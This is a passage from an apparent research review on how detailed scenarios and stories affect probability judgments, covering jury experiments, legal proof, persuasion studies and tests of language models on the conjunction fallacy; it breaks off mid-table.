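Energy companies, governments and climate researchers have used scenarios for decades. M. Granger Morgan and David Keith (2008) criticised the practice in *Improving the way we think about projecting future energy use and emissions of carbon dioxide*. Past projections of energy use had been overconfident, with ranges too narrow to include what later happened. Morgan and Keith argued that detailed storylines, which analysts hoped would widen these ranges, were more likely to narrow them. Each added detail makes a storyline seem more probable and other ways to reach the same outcome harder to think of.

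This criticism is compatible with Tetlock's finding that scenarios make people take too many futures seriously, because people can overestimate every future on a list and underestimate all those missing from it. The Stanford doctors likewise gave the unnamed diagnoses too little weight. A reader with four storylines about energy in 2050 may treat them as nearly the whole range of possibilities, although most possible futures resemble none of them. However, Morgan and Keith relied mainly on research about judgment in general and did not test people who use energy scenarios at work.

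Scenario planners reply that this criticism misunderstands their purpose. They use scenarios to explore what could happen, without assigning probabilities. Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at the oil company Shell in the 1970s, wanted scenarios to change how managers understood their business and did not judge them by whether they came true. A company can learn from scenarios without knowing how likely they are. If a planned refinery would lose money in three out of four different futures, its managers have found a weakness worth examining.

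The same issue divided climate researchers after 2000, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 emissions scenarios based on four storylines. It gave none of the scenarios a probability. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that governments need to know how likely the dangerous outcomes are, and that readers would otherwise guess for themselves. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, answered that future emissions depend on choices people have not yet made. They thought probabilities for such choices would give a false impression of precision.

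A scenario can reveal a weakness in a plan whatever its probability, as the planners rightly say, but a company deciding how much to spend on fixing the weakness needs some idea of how likely the scenario is. Leaving out a probability also does not stop readers from forming one. Carroll's students who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely, even though he gave them no probability. The planners' defence, which writers of AI scenarios could also offer, does not remove this effect.

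Experiments have produced mixed results on whether considering several scenarios makes people less overconfident. Paul Schoemaker (1993) found that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after building several scenarios. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found that conflicting scenarios widened people's ranges, but also that reading scenarios of any kind made people more confident in their forecasts. A forecaster could therefore give a wider range and still feel more confident in her forecast. A wider range is an improvement only if the earlier one was too narrow, which researchers can establish only by comparing many forecasts with what happened.

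How people use a set of scenarios may matter as much as how many there are. Redelmeier and colleagues advise physicians to compare possibilities described in similar detail, instead of weighing one specific diagnosis against everything else. They also suggest unpacking the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis to reduce overconfidence. Following this advice, a forecaster with a detailed story about how a government falls would work out equally detailed stories about how it survives.

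A simple check on a forecast is to add up the probabilities of competing outcomes, which should not total more than 100%. In the forecasting tournaments that identified the superforecasters, the organisers taught some participants to imagine more futures. The same lessons warned them against exceeding that total and against predicting too much change.

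## Stories and detail in jury experiments

Jurors judge accounts of the past, but like readers of a scenario about the future, they must decide whether a sequence of events is believable. Each witness, however, describes only part of what happened, jurors hear the parts out of order, and often nobody can testify about the defendant's motives.

In *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, the psychologists Pennington and Hastie (1987) propose that jurors build a story from the evidence, arranging it into a series of events with causes and intentions. Jurors fill the gaps using what they know about similar events and what they expect a story to contain. The judge tells them what each possible verdict requires, and they choose the verdict that best fits their story. For example, a juror may have to decide whether a man who was "pinned against a wall" was "unable to escape", as a plea of self-defence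 requires. If her story lacks something that a guilty verdict requires, she should acquit.

In this story model, jurors' confidence depends on three qualities of the story, which Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, define as follows:

- **Coverage** is how much of the evidence the story accounts for.
- **Coherence** combines consistency (the story does not contradict itself or the evidence the juror believes), plausibility (it matches what usually happens) and completeness (it has all its parts, including motives).
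- **Uniqueness** means that no other coherent story explains the evidence.

The model's prediction about completeness is the part closest to the conjunction fallacy. When a juror fills a gap in a story by inferring a motive, the added detail makes the story less probable, but the model predicts that she will find it more convincing, as students did when Tversky and Kahneman added a motive to the murder problem.

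Coverage, the extent to which a story accounts for the evidence, is a better reason for confidence. If the prosecution's story explains the blood on a defendant's car and the defence's story does not, the blood should count in the prosecution's favour. But the conjunction rule still applies after the juror has considered the blood, so the whole story cannot be more probable than any one of its parts.

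### The same evidence in a different order

In earlier studies, Pennington and Hastie had found that mock jurors who chose different verdicts had also constructed different stories. The jurors also tended to recognise sentences that fitted their own story as part of the evidence, even when those sentences had not been in it. But the jurors could have chosen a verdict for other reasons and then made up a story to justify it. To find out whether stories influence verdicts, Pennington and Hastie varied how easily jurors could construct a story.

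They recorded a 100-sentence summary of a real murder trial, with 50 statements for each side, and played it to 130 students. Students heard each side's statements either in the order the events had happened (story order) or in the order witnesses had given them at the trial (witness order). The prosecution always went first. The students then chose between murder and not guilty, and the table shows the share who chose murder.

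| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

All the students heard the same statements, but the conviction rate ranged from 31% to 78%. On average, the rate rose by about 22 percentage points when the prosecution used story order and fell by about 26 when the defence did. When both sides used the same kind of order, neither gained much advantage from it.

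The experiment is good evidence that people are more easily persuaded by a case when they can turn it into a story. Both orders contained the same facts, so it does not show that people prefer a more detailed story. It also can't show which order produced better verdicts. Story order may have helped students see how strong a side's case was, by making clear real connections between its statements that they missed in witness order.

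Students who heard both sides in story order were more confident in their verdicts than the other students were. This result fits poorly with the model, whose principle of uniqueness suggests that jurors should be less sure of either story when both are easy to build. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted the result, but they took it as further evidence that the strength of the competing story matters.

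*The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (Hastie, 1999) describes two smaller experiments. In one, 75% of mock jurors convicted when an opening statement had introduced the prosecution's story, compared with 40% when it had introduced the defence's. The reported statistics match a sample of 20 people in each group, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. In the other, 48% to 54% convicted after hearing a weak defence story and 42% to 45% after hearing none. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, a weak alternative can make the main story more convincing than no alternative would.

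Jurors also rely on mental pictures of typical crimes. Many picture a kidnapping as someone taking a child from its parents and demanding a ransom. Hastie and Pennington write in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* that conviction rates are lower for crimes that meet the legal definition of kidnapping but do not fit this picture. This resembles judgment by representativeness, because the law does not require a child or a ransom.

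Hastie and Pennington also conclude that jurors pay too little attention to the credibility of witnesses and the strength of each inference. The four trial judges they observed in a pilot study also built stories, but spent much more time on both. But legal experience does not seem to prevent every bias. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) used summaries of real cases and found no sign that the order of evidence affected judges, prosecutors and attorneys less than it affected lay people.

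### Trivial details from eyewitnesses

Jurors judge witnesses partly by how much detail they give. Bell and Loftus (1988), in *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, had mock jurors read about a car that hit a pedestrian, and about a robbery and murder. The eyewitnesses for the two sides contradicted each other. The amount of detail each side's witnesses gave influenced how credible the jurors found them, how the jurors divided the blame for the accident, and whether they thought the murder defendant was guilty.

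In *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, the psychologist Brad Bell describes experiments that he and Elizabeth Loftus published in 1989. In one, students read about a criminal case in which a prosecution witness identified the defendant as the culprit and a defence witness said it was someone else. Depending on the version, the defence witness recalled that the culprit had dropped "a few store items" or "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". The prosecution witness mentioned only "a few store items", and in one version she admitted, when asked, that she could not remember what they were.

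In that version, 47% of the students convicted when the defence witness was vague, but only 6% did when the defence witness named the sweets and the drink. When nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items, the extra detail had no significant effect.

The students seem to have treated the items as a test of the witness's memory. They thought the defence witness remembered the culprit's face better when the testimony included the details. Some mock jurors in the 1988 murder case had given a similar reason for their judgments. The contrast between the two witnesses was probably clearest when the other witness admitted she had forgotten the details.

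Such reasoning can be sound. Suppose that half of the witnesses to crimes like this get a good look at the culprit. If 60% of those witnesses can name the items and only 20% of the others can, then 75% of the witnesses who name them got a good look. The juror is right to give their testimony more weight. She would commit the conjunction fallacy only if, after hearing the testimony, she judged "another man did it and dropped a Diet Pepsi" more probable than "another man did it".

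The inference fails if people who remember small details are no better at remembering faces. Bell cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe, in which people who correctly identified a culprit had less accurate memories of peripheral details. A witness who studies the culprit's face may pay little attention to what the culprit is carrying. Trivial details do not always persuade people. In four later studies, Bell and Jones found that minor details had no significant effect on how honest a person seemed.

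Details in a story about the future cannot support the same inference. A witness may be able to name the Milk Duds because she saw them fall, but a writer describing a future war has not seen it and can simply invent the name of the ship that fires the first shot. Detail can still be evidence of expertise. If a naval officer's account of a blockade includes practical problems that a novice would miss, readers have reason to trust the officer's understanding of blockades, but much less reason to think that this blockade will happen.

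Lawyers can also check a witness's details against other evidence. In O.J. Simpson's murder trial, the prosecution committed itself early to a detailed account of the police investigation. Hastie and Pennington note that this helped the defence, which found many small inconsistencies in how different investigators described their work. A reader can also check a scenario about the future for contradictions, but can't compare most of its details with real events until later.

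### Guilt of two crimes

In *Is There a Conjunction Fallacy in Legal Probabilistic Decision Making?*, Wojciechowski and Pothos (2018) tested the conjunction rule on 40 judges, 40 prosecutors and attorneys, and 40 people without legal training. They used summaries of real Polish cases in which one suspect faced two charges.

Each participant read three cases and rated the suspect's guilt from 1 ("definitely innocent") to 10 ("definitely guilty"). In some cases they rated each crime separately, and in others they gave a single rating for both crimes together. No one gave both kinds of rating for the same case, so the test was indirect.

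When the suspect was in fact guilty of both crimes, lay participants gave an average rating of 9.4 for the two together and 8.6 for each one alone, a conjunction error with respect to both crimes. The judges gave 8.8 for both crimes and 9.5 for one of the single crimes. This difference was in the correct direction but narrowly missed statistical significance. The ratings by prosecutors and attorneys did not differ significantly. No group made the error when the suspect was innocent.

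Wojciechowski and Pothos suggest that lay people may see a suspect as either guilty in general or not guilty at all. That belief could justify rating the two crimes together as highly as each one alone, but no higher. The labels on the scale may also have led people without legal training to give a higher number to a suspect who seemed guilty of more, while judges and lawyers are used to considering each charge separately.

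The groups also differed in age as well as legal training, with the lay participants about ten years younger than the judges on average. Wojciechowski, an attorney, recruited everyone through personal and professional contacts.

### The conjunction problem in legal proof

Multiplying probabilities also creates a problem for the law itself. In an American civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that each element of a claim is more likely than not. Suppose a patient sues a surgeon and must prove that the surgeon was careless and that the operation caused the patient's injury. If the evidence supports each element with a probability of 70%, and the two are independent, the patient has proved both. But the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so the claim as a whole is slightly more likely to be false than true.

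If courts consider each element separately, plaintiffs can win claims that are probably unfounded. If three independent elements each have a 70% probability, the probability that all three are true is 34%. If courts instead require the whole claim to be more likely than not, the plaintiff must prove each of two equally likely elements to a probability of about 71%, or each of five to about 87%. The difficulty of winning would then depend on how many elements the law happens to divide the claim into.

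The elements of a claim are often related, for example when the same witness supports more than one. Two elements with a probability of 70% each can have a joint probability anywhere between 40% and 70%. A positive correlation can therefore raise the probability of the whole claim above 50%, but the plaintiff cannot assume that the elements are related in this way.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised the conjunction problem in his 1977 book *The Probable and the Provable*, as part of a case against using mathematical probability to analyse legal proof. He proposed inductive probability instead, under which a conjunction has as much support as its least supported part. This measure satisfies the conjunction rule but not the multiplication rule, so adding a well-supported element does not weaken a claim.

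In *Cohen on inductive probability and the law of evidence* (1987), Schoeman criticised the six arguments in Cohen's book. Cohen withdrew one of them, defended the rest and added another in *On analyzing the standards of forensic evidence* (1987). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* still lists conjunction among the challenges for probabilistic theories of proof.

The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo offer a solution that resembles the story model. According to their theory of relative plausibility, civil courts compare the plaintiff's whole account with the defendant's and choose the more plausible one. In the surgeon's case, there are four possible accounts:

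| | Operation caused the injury | Something else caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon was careless | 49% | 21% |
| Surgeon was careful | 21% | 9% |

The patient's account is more than twice as probable as any other, so the patient wins if the surgeon has to defend just one alternative. But the surgeon is not liable under any of the three alternatives, and their combined probability is 51%. Comparing the patient's account with one alternative avoids the problem only by leaving out the other two.

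Defendants sometimes offer several accounts. O. J. Simpson's lawyers suggested that professional killers had committed the murders, that the police had planted blood, and that investigators had contaminated the samples. A juror could doubt the prosecution's story without deciding which of these was true. Likewise, a forecaster may rightly judge one scenario more likely than each of its rivals and still think it probably won't happen.

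*Evidence, probability, and relative plausibility*, a later defence of the theory, reports that 16 of 20 commentators more or less agreed that scholars were moving towards it, although the organisers had chosen them as critics. This agreement does not settle whether the theory solves the conjunction problem. Wittlin, in *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*, argues that the theory does not solve it, but that the problem does not seriously threaten the accuracy of verdicts under either approach.

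In the surgeon's case, the loss of accuracy is small, because a verdict for the patient has a 51% chance of being wrong, compared with 49% for a verdict for the surgeon. With three independent elements at 70% each, however, a verdict for the plaintiff would have a 66% chance of being wrong. How much the problem matters in real courts therefore depends on how many elements are seriously disputed and how closely they are connected.

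## Stories and detail in persuasion experiments

Mock jurors weigh two accounts of the same events, but in most persuasion experiments people receive a single message, and researchers measure how far it moves their opinions. Messages can vary in their form, their language and the amount of information they contain. A leaflet about flooding could tell the story of one family's escape, describe the smell of the mud in the kitchen without telling a story, or list in dry language the height of the river, the number of houses at risk and the cost of a new wall. A detailed scenario usually combines narrative form, vivid language and many specific claims, but psychologists have mostly studied these features separately, with different results.

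### Absorption in a story

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) define transportation as absorption in a story, when a reader's attention, mental images and feelings all focus on its events. They expected absorbed readers to be easier to persuade because such readers may lose sight of facts that contradict the story and be less inclined to argue with it. Absorbed readers may also feel they have lived through the events, and may adopt the views of characters they like.

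Green and Brock measured transportation with a 15-item questionnaire on matters such as how easily readers could picture the events and whether their minds wandered. In the first three experiments, 97, 69 and 274 students read a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall. They then gave their views on matters that the story implied but did not discuss, such as whether psychiatric patients should be allowed out unsupervised. Across all three, the more absorbed half of the readers held views closer to those the story implied.

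In two of the questions, students estimated how often someone is stabbed to death in the United States, from every 10 minutes to every month, and how often this happens at a mall in Ohio, from once a week to once in 50 years. Each question had eight options, and the more absorbed readers' answers were roughly half an option higher per question. The options covered such a wide range that half an option could mean an estimate nearly twice as high.

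People who already thought violence was common may have found the story more gripping, so these comparisons do not show that absorption caused the higher estimates. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students who had stated their views five to nine weeks before reading. The students' earlier views did not predict how absorbed they became, and the more absorbed readers changed their views more. But Green and Brock report changes in views about psychiatric patients and whether the world is just, not about how common violence is.

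Absorbed readers were also less critical. In the second experiment, students went back through the story and circled anything that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled 4 passages on average, and the others circled 10 or 11. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* found that, among 152 students, those more absorbed in a story also thought it more realistic. Absorption may make readers overlook flaws, but noticing flaws may also keep them from becoming absorbed.

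Only the fourth experiment changed how absorbed people were. Students read about a boy and his dog who are starving on an iceberg, but do not turn on each other and are rescued. Some read it normally, while others had to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grader, which made them less absorbed. On a seven-point scale of agreement with ideas about loyalty and friendship, the averages were 4.86 for normal readers, 4.65 for those looking for difficult words, and 4.50 for people who had read an unrelated story or none. This experiment is better evidence that absorption changes opinions. However, the students looking for difficult words also remembered slightly less of the story, and the difference in agreement was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for memory of the story.

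### Fact, fiction and dreams

Green and Brock also varied what they told students about the murder story's source. Some students read that it was a newspaper report and others that it was a short story from a fiction magazine. In the third experiment, a further group read that it was a doctor's dream. The label had no reliable effect on how absorbed students became or on what they believed afterwards.

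About a third of the students in these experiments could not correctly say afterwards whether the story was supposed to be true, so the labels may have failed because students did not notice or remember them. For the story about the boy and the dog, Green and Brock made students confirm before reading whether it was fact or fiction. Almost all of them remembered, but the label still made no detectable difference.

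A true report of a murder, unlike an invented one, is at least weak evidence of how often such murders happen, so readers who used the story only as evidence should have responded less to the version labeled fiction. The events in a scenario about the future are also invented, and calling them an illustration may not stop readers from treating them as evidence. But these experiments could have missed a modest effect of the label. Among students who remembered the label, Green and Brock found the factual version more persuasive on some questions and the fictional version more persuasive on another.

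### How much stories persuade

*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined many experiments on whether people who read, heard or watched a story moved towards its point of view. The table shows the average correlations; zero would mean the story had no effect.

| Outcome | Studies | Participants | Correlation |
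|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 37 | 7,376 | .17 |
| Attitudes | 40 | 7,132 | .19 |
| Intentions | 28 | 5,211 | .17 |
| Behaviour | 5 | 978 | .23 |

A correlation of .17 equals a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. If one person who has seen the story and one who has not are picked at random, the first will hold the belief closer to the story's about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if stories had no effect. Braddock and Dillard found mixed results on whether a story's being fictional mattered, which fits the inconsistent results among students who remembered Green and Brock's labels.

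Stories about health seem to have a smaller effect. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* combined 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found an average correlation of only .063. Audio and video stories had a significant effect but printed ones did not, so results from films may not apply to written scenarios.

Stories can change people's minds without being more persuasive than other kinds of messages. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude* compared stories with statistics in health campaigns and concluded that statistics are better at changing beliefs and attitudes, while stories are better at changing what people intend to do. Its explanation is that intentions depend more on feelings, which stories appeal to. If so, a story about a flood might persuade more people to buy insurance than a table of past floods would,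 but the table would do more to change their views about the risk.

### Vivid language

Psychologists call information vivid if it is concrete, emotionally interesting and easy to picture, or if it feels close in time or place. Advertisers and health campaigners often assume that vivid messages are more persuasive. Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". They attributed the mixed results mainly to the many loosely defined ways researchers had tried to make messages vivid.

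Six years later, the same two psychologists and two colleagues suggested why people still believe that vividness persuades. In two experiments, people judged vivid messages more persuasive than dull ones, but the vivid messages did not change their attitudes any more than the dull ones did. A reader who calls a scenario compelling may therefore be describing how it is written, even if it hasn't changed her mind.

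Vivid language can even make a message less persuasive. Frey and Eagly found that people who heard a recorded editorial in concrete language agreed with it less than those who heard an abstract version, and suggested that the vivid material had distracted listeners from the argument. Smith and Shaffer, in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, propose that the effect depends on whether the vivid parts fit the message's theme. In an appeal for flood defences, for example, describing the smell of mud might strengthen the message, but a colourful portrait of the mayor might weaken it. *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* instead proposes that the effect depends on the favourability of the information that comes to mind.

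Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and reached a more positive conclusion than Taylor and Thompson. On average, vivid messages moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than dull ones and intentions by 0.39. Blondé and Girandola found no support for the idea that vivid details must fit the argument to persuade. The effect on attitudes was larger for positive topics, such as a product for sale, than for negative ones, such as a disease.

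The true average is probably smaller. Without the most extreme results, the effects fall to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions. Blondé and Girandola left out 30 of the 57 eligible articles because they could not obtain the text or the necessary figures. They also excluded experiments that reported a non-significant result without giving averages, which would tend to make vividness look more effective. Their test for missing unpublished studies came close to statistical significance but did not reach it.

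The average also covers very different comparisons, including concrete against abstract words, photographs against diagrams, and personal accounts against neutral information. The largest effect on intentions, 2.22 standard deviations, came from an experiment by de Wit, Das and Vet that compared a personal account with statistics, and so tested narrative as much as vividness. Changing only how concrete the information was affected intentions less than other methods did. The meta-analysis is therefore only weak evidence that concrete wording alone would make a written scenario much more convincing.

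### The number of specific claims

The largest study of specific claims used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

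The researchers randomly gave the models different instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average. Those told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, more than with any other strategy, including storytelling. A short political conversation may not give a reader much chance to become absorbed in a story, so this does not show that facts would also persuade people more than a well-written novel.

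Hackenburg and colleagues then used a language model and professional fact-checkers to count the claims that could be fact-checked, and found 466,769 in about 91,000 conversations. Strategies that led to more claims were generally more persuasive, with a correlation of .76, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of agreement. The correlation is very uncertain, with an interval from .05 to .99, because it compares only a handful of strategies.

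The number of claims can't fully explain how persuasive a conversation is. In another test, the researchers had a model write at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. For the openly available models, this raised the effect by 2.3 points but added only about one claim per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claim would account for less than a fifth of the improvement. The chosen replies were probably better in other ways, such as their choice of facts or how well they answered the participant.

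Instructions or extra training that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate on average. Even if accuracy stayed the same, a longer list of claims would be less likely to be entirely true. If each claim has a 90% chance of being correct and errors are independent, a list of 10 claims has a 35% chance of containing no errors, and a list of 25 has a 7% chance.

But an argument does not usually need all its claims to be true. If someone gives five reasons for building a flood wall, the case could still hold if one of them is wrong. Adding a sound reason can justify more confidence in the conclusion, whereas adding an event to a scenario cannot make it more probable. The experiments show that people respond to a large amount of apparent evidence, but not whether they respond the same way to a large number of predicted events.

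Later experiments looked at why AI systems persuade people better than human experts do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several models with 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Although the debaters chose the issues and prepared in advance, the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more. The AI replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

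The researchers then limited an AI system to replies of about 51 words, sent at roughly the speed of a human writer. Its lead over the debaters, who had by then received further coaching, fell from 4.1 points to zero. The AI's advantage therefore came from how much it could write and how quickly. Because the limit changed length and speed together, this comparison cannot separate the effect of the number of claims from other effects, such as the impression made by a long, immediate reply.

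Coaching also provides evidence of how much the claims matter, because it led debaters to make about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation. At the earlier estimate of 0.3 points per claim, that should have made them about half a point more persuasive. The measured improvement was 1 point, but the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 2.5. The result is consistent with the earlier estimate but too imprecise to confirm it.

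Few people learn about a scenario by talking with its author. In the 2025 experiments, a 200-word written message from a model changed opinions by about 7 points, and conversations with the same models were 41% to 52% more persuasive. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the change from conversations with one model remained.

### Changes in attitude and changes in probability

Most of these experiments measured whether people agreed with a position, liked a product or intended to do something, not how likely they thought an event was. A homeowner who reads about a family's escape from a flood may become more willing to pay for a flood wall because she now sees how much she could lose, even if she thinks a flood is no more likely than before. Another reader may decide that a flood is more likely but still oppose the wall because of its cost. Researchers therefore can't tell from attitudes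 alone whether a story changed how likely people think an event is.

The effect sizes do not translate into probabilities either. A 10-point rise in agreement with a policy is not a 10-percentage-point rise in the judged chance of an event. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations could be a large or small change in probability, depending on how much people's estimates differ to begin with.

Results for beliefs should be more relevant to judged probability, but researchers use the word "belief" broadly. For example, Green and Brock counted the view that psychiatric patients should have supervision as a belief, although it is an opinion about policy. *The Persuasive Effects of Narrative Entertainment* sorts the outcomes of such experiments into norms, beliefs, priorities, attitudes, intentions and behaviour, with no separate category for judged probability.

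Among the experiments described here, the questions about stabbings come closest to measuring probability, but they were about stabbings in general, not the events in the story. A reader who raises her estimate of stabbings at malls may be overreacting to one case, but she has not broken the conjunction rule. Carroll's election experiment and the study of forecasters in Istanbul are therefore better evidence about scenarios, because participants in both judged how likely a specific future event was.

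Persuasion research gives some reason to expect that an absorbing story will make readers less critical and that a label will not fully protect them from its influence. We can't tell from this research how much a detailed scenario raises readers' probability estimates. Researchers could measure this by giving one group a one-sentence forecast, a second group the same forecast with supporting evidence, and a third group a detailed story that ends in the same outcome. All three groups would estimate the probability of that outcome, and the third would also estimate the probability that all the events in the story would happen.

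## Tests of language models

People also use language models to forecast events and write scenarios. Someone who asks a chatbot how a war might begin can get a detailed story and a probability from the same system. If that system assigns too high a probability to detailed outcomes, its estimate will not correct the impression that the story makes.

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large collection of text. Much of this text comes from people who make the mistakes described above, so a model could learn to make them too. But the text also includes the Linda problem, often with the correct answer and an explanation. A model that answers "bank teller" may be applying the conjunction rule or only repeating a textbook answer. Researchers therefore change the problem so that remembering the answer is not enough to solve it.

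### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

Early language models made the usual human mistake. OpenAI's GPT-3 chose the feminist bank teller in the original Linda problem (Binz and Schulz, 2022, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*). *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (Suri, Slater and colleagues, 2023) used a similar problem about a woman who might be an artist or an artist who likes to read. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, chose the conjunction 18 times out of 20, compared with 10 out of 20 people. All 20 ChatGPT answers were to the same question, so they do not show how often it would make the error on others.

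Later models did better. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked language models ten questions from research on human beliefs, including one about the conjunction fallacy. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered all ten. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) reports that Imannezhad and colleagues (2026) found that 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments violated the conjunction rule, compared with 58.5% of people's.

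### Changing a familiar problem

A model that answers a well-known question correctly can fail when the wording changes. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in Jev 1.13.0, a decision model from TypeSafe AI, tested between 30 September and 5 October 2026. Jev takes a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a choice and a probability for each answer instead of written text.

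The researchers tested Jev on a classic conjunction problem and an edited version of it. Both asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev answered the original correctly all 500 times. It answered the edited version incorrectly all 500 times, giving the correct answer an average probability of less than 3%.

Each of these results comes from a single question asked 500 times, so the contrast could reflect a peculiarity of the edited version. Imperatrice and colleagues therefore wrote 30 more problems, which varied in subject, wording, language and the plausibility of the added detail, and asked each one 500 times. Jev gave the wrong answer 54% of the time, slightly worse than chance, but its answers were not random, since it was always right on 11 problems and always wrong on 9.

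Jev's accuracy also depended on the order of the answers. It was right 52% of the time when the conjunction came second and 40% when it came first. On two problems, reversing the order changed its answers from always wrong to always right. The order would not affect a system that applied the conjunction rule.

Imperatrice and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that Jev had memorised the original problem. TypeSafe AI designed Jev for fast decisions, so Jev's error rate may not apply to models that write out their reasoning before answering.

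Research on other probability puzzles also suggests that models benefit from familiar wording. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (June 2026), Avena, Bet and Busoni tested eight models with and without step-by-step reasoning: ChatGPT 5.4, Grok 4, Gemini 3.1, Mistral Large 3, Qwen 3.5, Kimi 2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5. The average score was 0.96 out of 1 on 50 textbook exercises but only 0.59 on 20 problems with counterintuitive answers. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning did best on the counterintuitive problems, at 0.84.

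That gap may only mean that the counterintuitive problems were harder. A better test of recall compared famous puzzles with disguised versions that had the same mathematical structure. The models were almost perfect on most of the famous versions, but their performance fell by an average of more than 20% on the disguised ones. Some models recognised the original puzzle despite the disguise, so familiarity could help more than this drop suggests. These results concern probability puzzles in general and do not show how often the models commit the conjunction fallacy.

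Remembering a famous answer can also cause errors. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car, and the host then opens another door that he knows hides a sheep. The contestant should switch to the remaining door. Avena and colleagues changed the prize to a particular one of the two sheep, which the host cannot tell apart. If he opens a door and reveals the wrong sheep, the contestant should stay with the first door, which hides the right sheep two times out of three. Several models still recommended switching.

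Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, studied this kind of error by making 97 well-known puzzles easy. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, but proving this takes some work. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the answer is easy, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

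The models included OpenAI's o1 and o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They did well on the original puzzles but poorly on these "unpuzzles", often reusing steps from the solutions to the harder puzzles. One unpuzzle was a version of the Linda problem without the trap, and o1 gave the classic solution.

Malek and colleagues also rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with the same easy logic but a new setting, for example changing chameleons to football fans. Every model did better with the new setting. The models could therefore handle the reasoning, and their mistakes came at least partly from remembering the original puzzle. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

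### Separate and joint questions

A language model usually has no access to answers it gave in other conversations, so asking it questions in separate conversations is like asking different groups in an indirect test. *From Prompts to Posteriors* treats consistency within a single chat as a weaker requirement than consistency across separate chats.

In late 2026, Jhang compared asking models for four probability estimates in separate conversations with asking for all four at once, using 20 newly written character sketches. One describes Tomasz, who hikes nearly every weekend and records every bird species he sees. The models estimated the probability that he drives a long-haul truck, that he belongs to a birdwatching club, that both are true, and that at least one is.

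Jhang measured how far the estimate for the conjunction exceeded that for the less likely fact, such as driving a truck. Asking for the two estimates separately raised this difference by 2.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 3.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its low reasoning setting and 3.3 at its high one. These effects were statistically reliable but smaller than the 5 points Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

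Even when asked separately, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high setting gave the conjunction a lower average probability than the less likely fact, so the increase does not mean that the models usually broke the rule. But an average can hide violations on individual sketches. The comparison also cannot show whether joint questions helped by making the overlap visible or by letting the models adjust each number to the others.

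Jhang mainly wanted to find out whether asking a model for several estimates reduces its biases. People are sometimes more accurate when they average more than one of their own estimates. Jhang asked the models for five estimates, each with a weight, and calculated the weighted average. This had no confirmed effect on the conjunction problems, whether the models answered the questions separately or together.

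### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting questions are a more practical test, and researchers can check the answers for consistency years before anyone knows what will happen. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) devised ten such checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles, combined them into related questions, and asked a model each one separately. The table shows how often o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed four of the checks.

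| What the forecasts must satisfy | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
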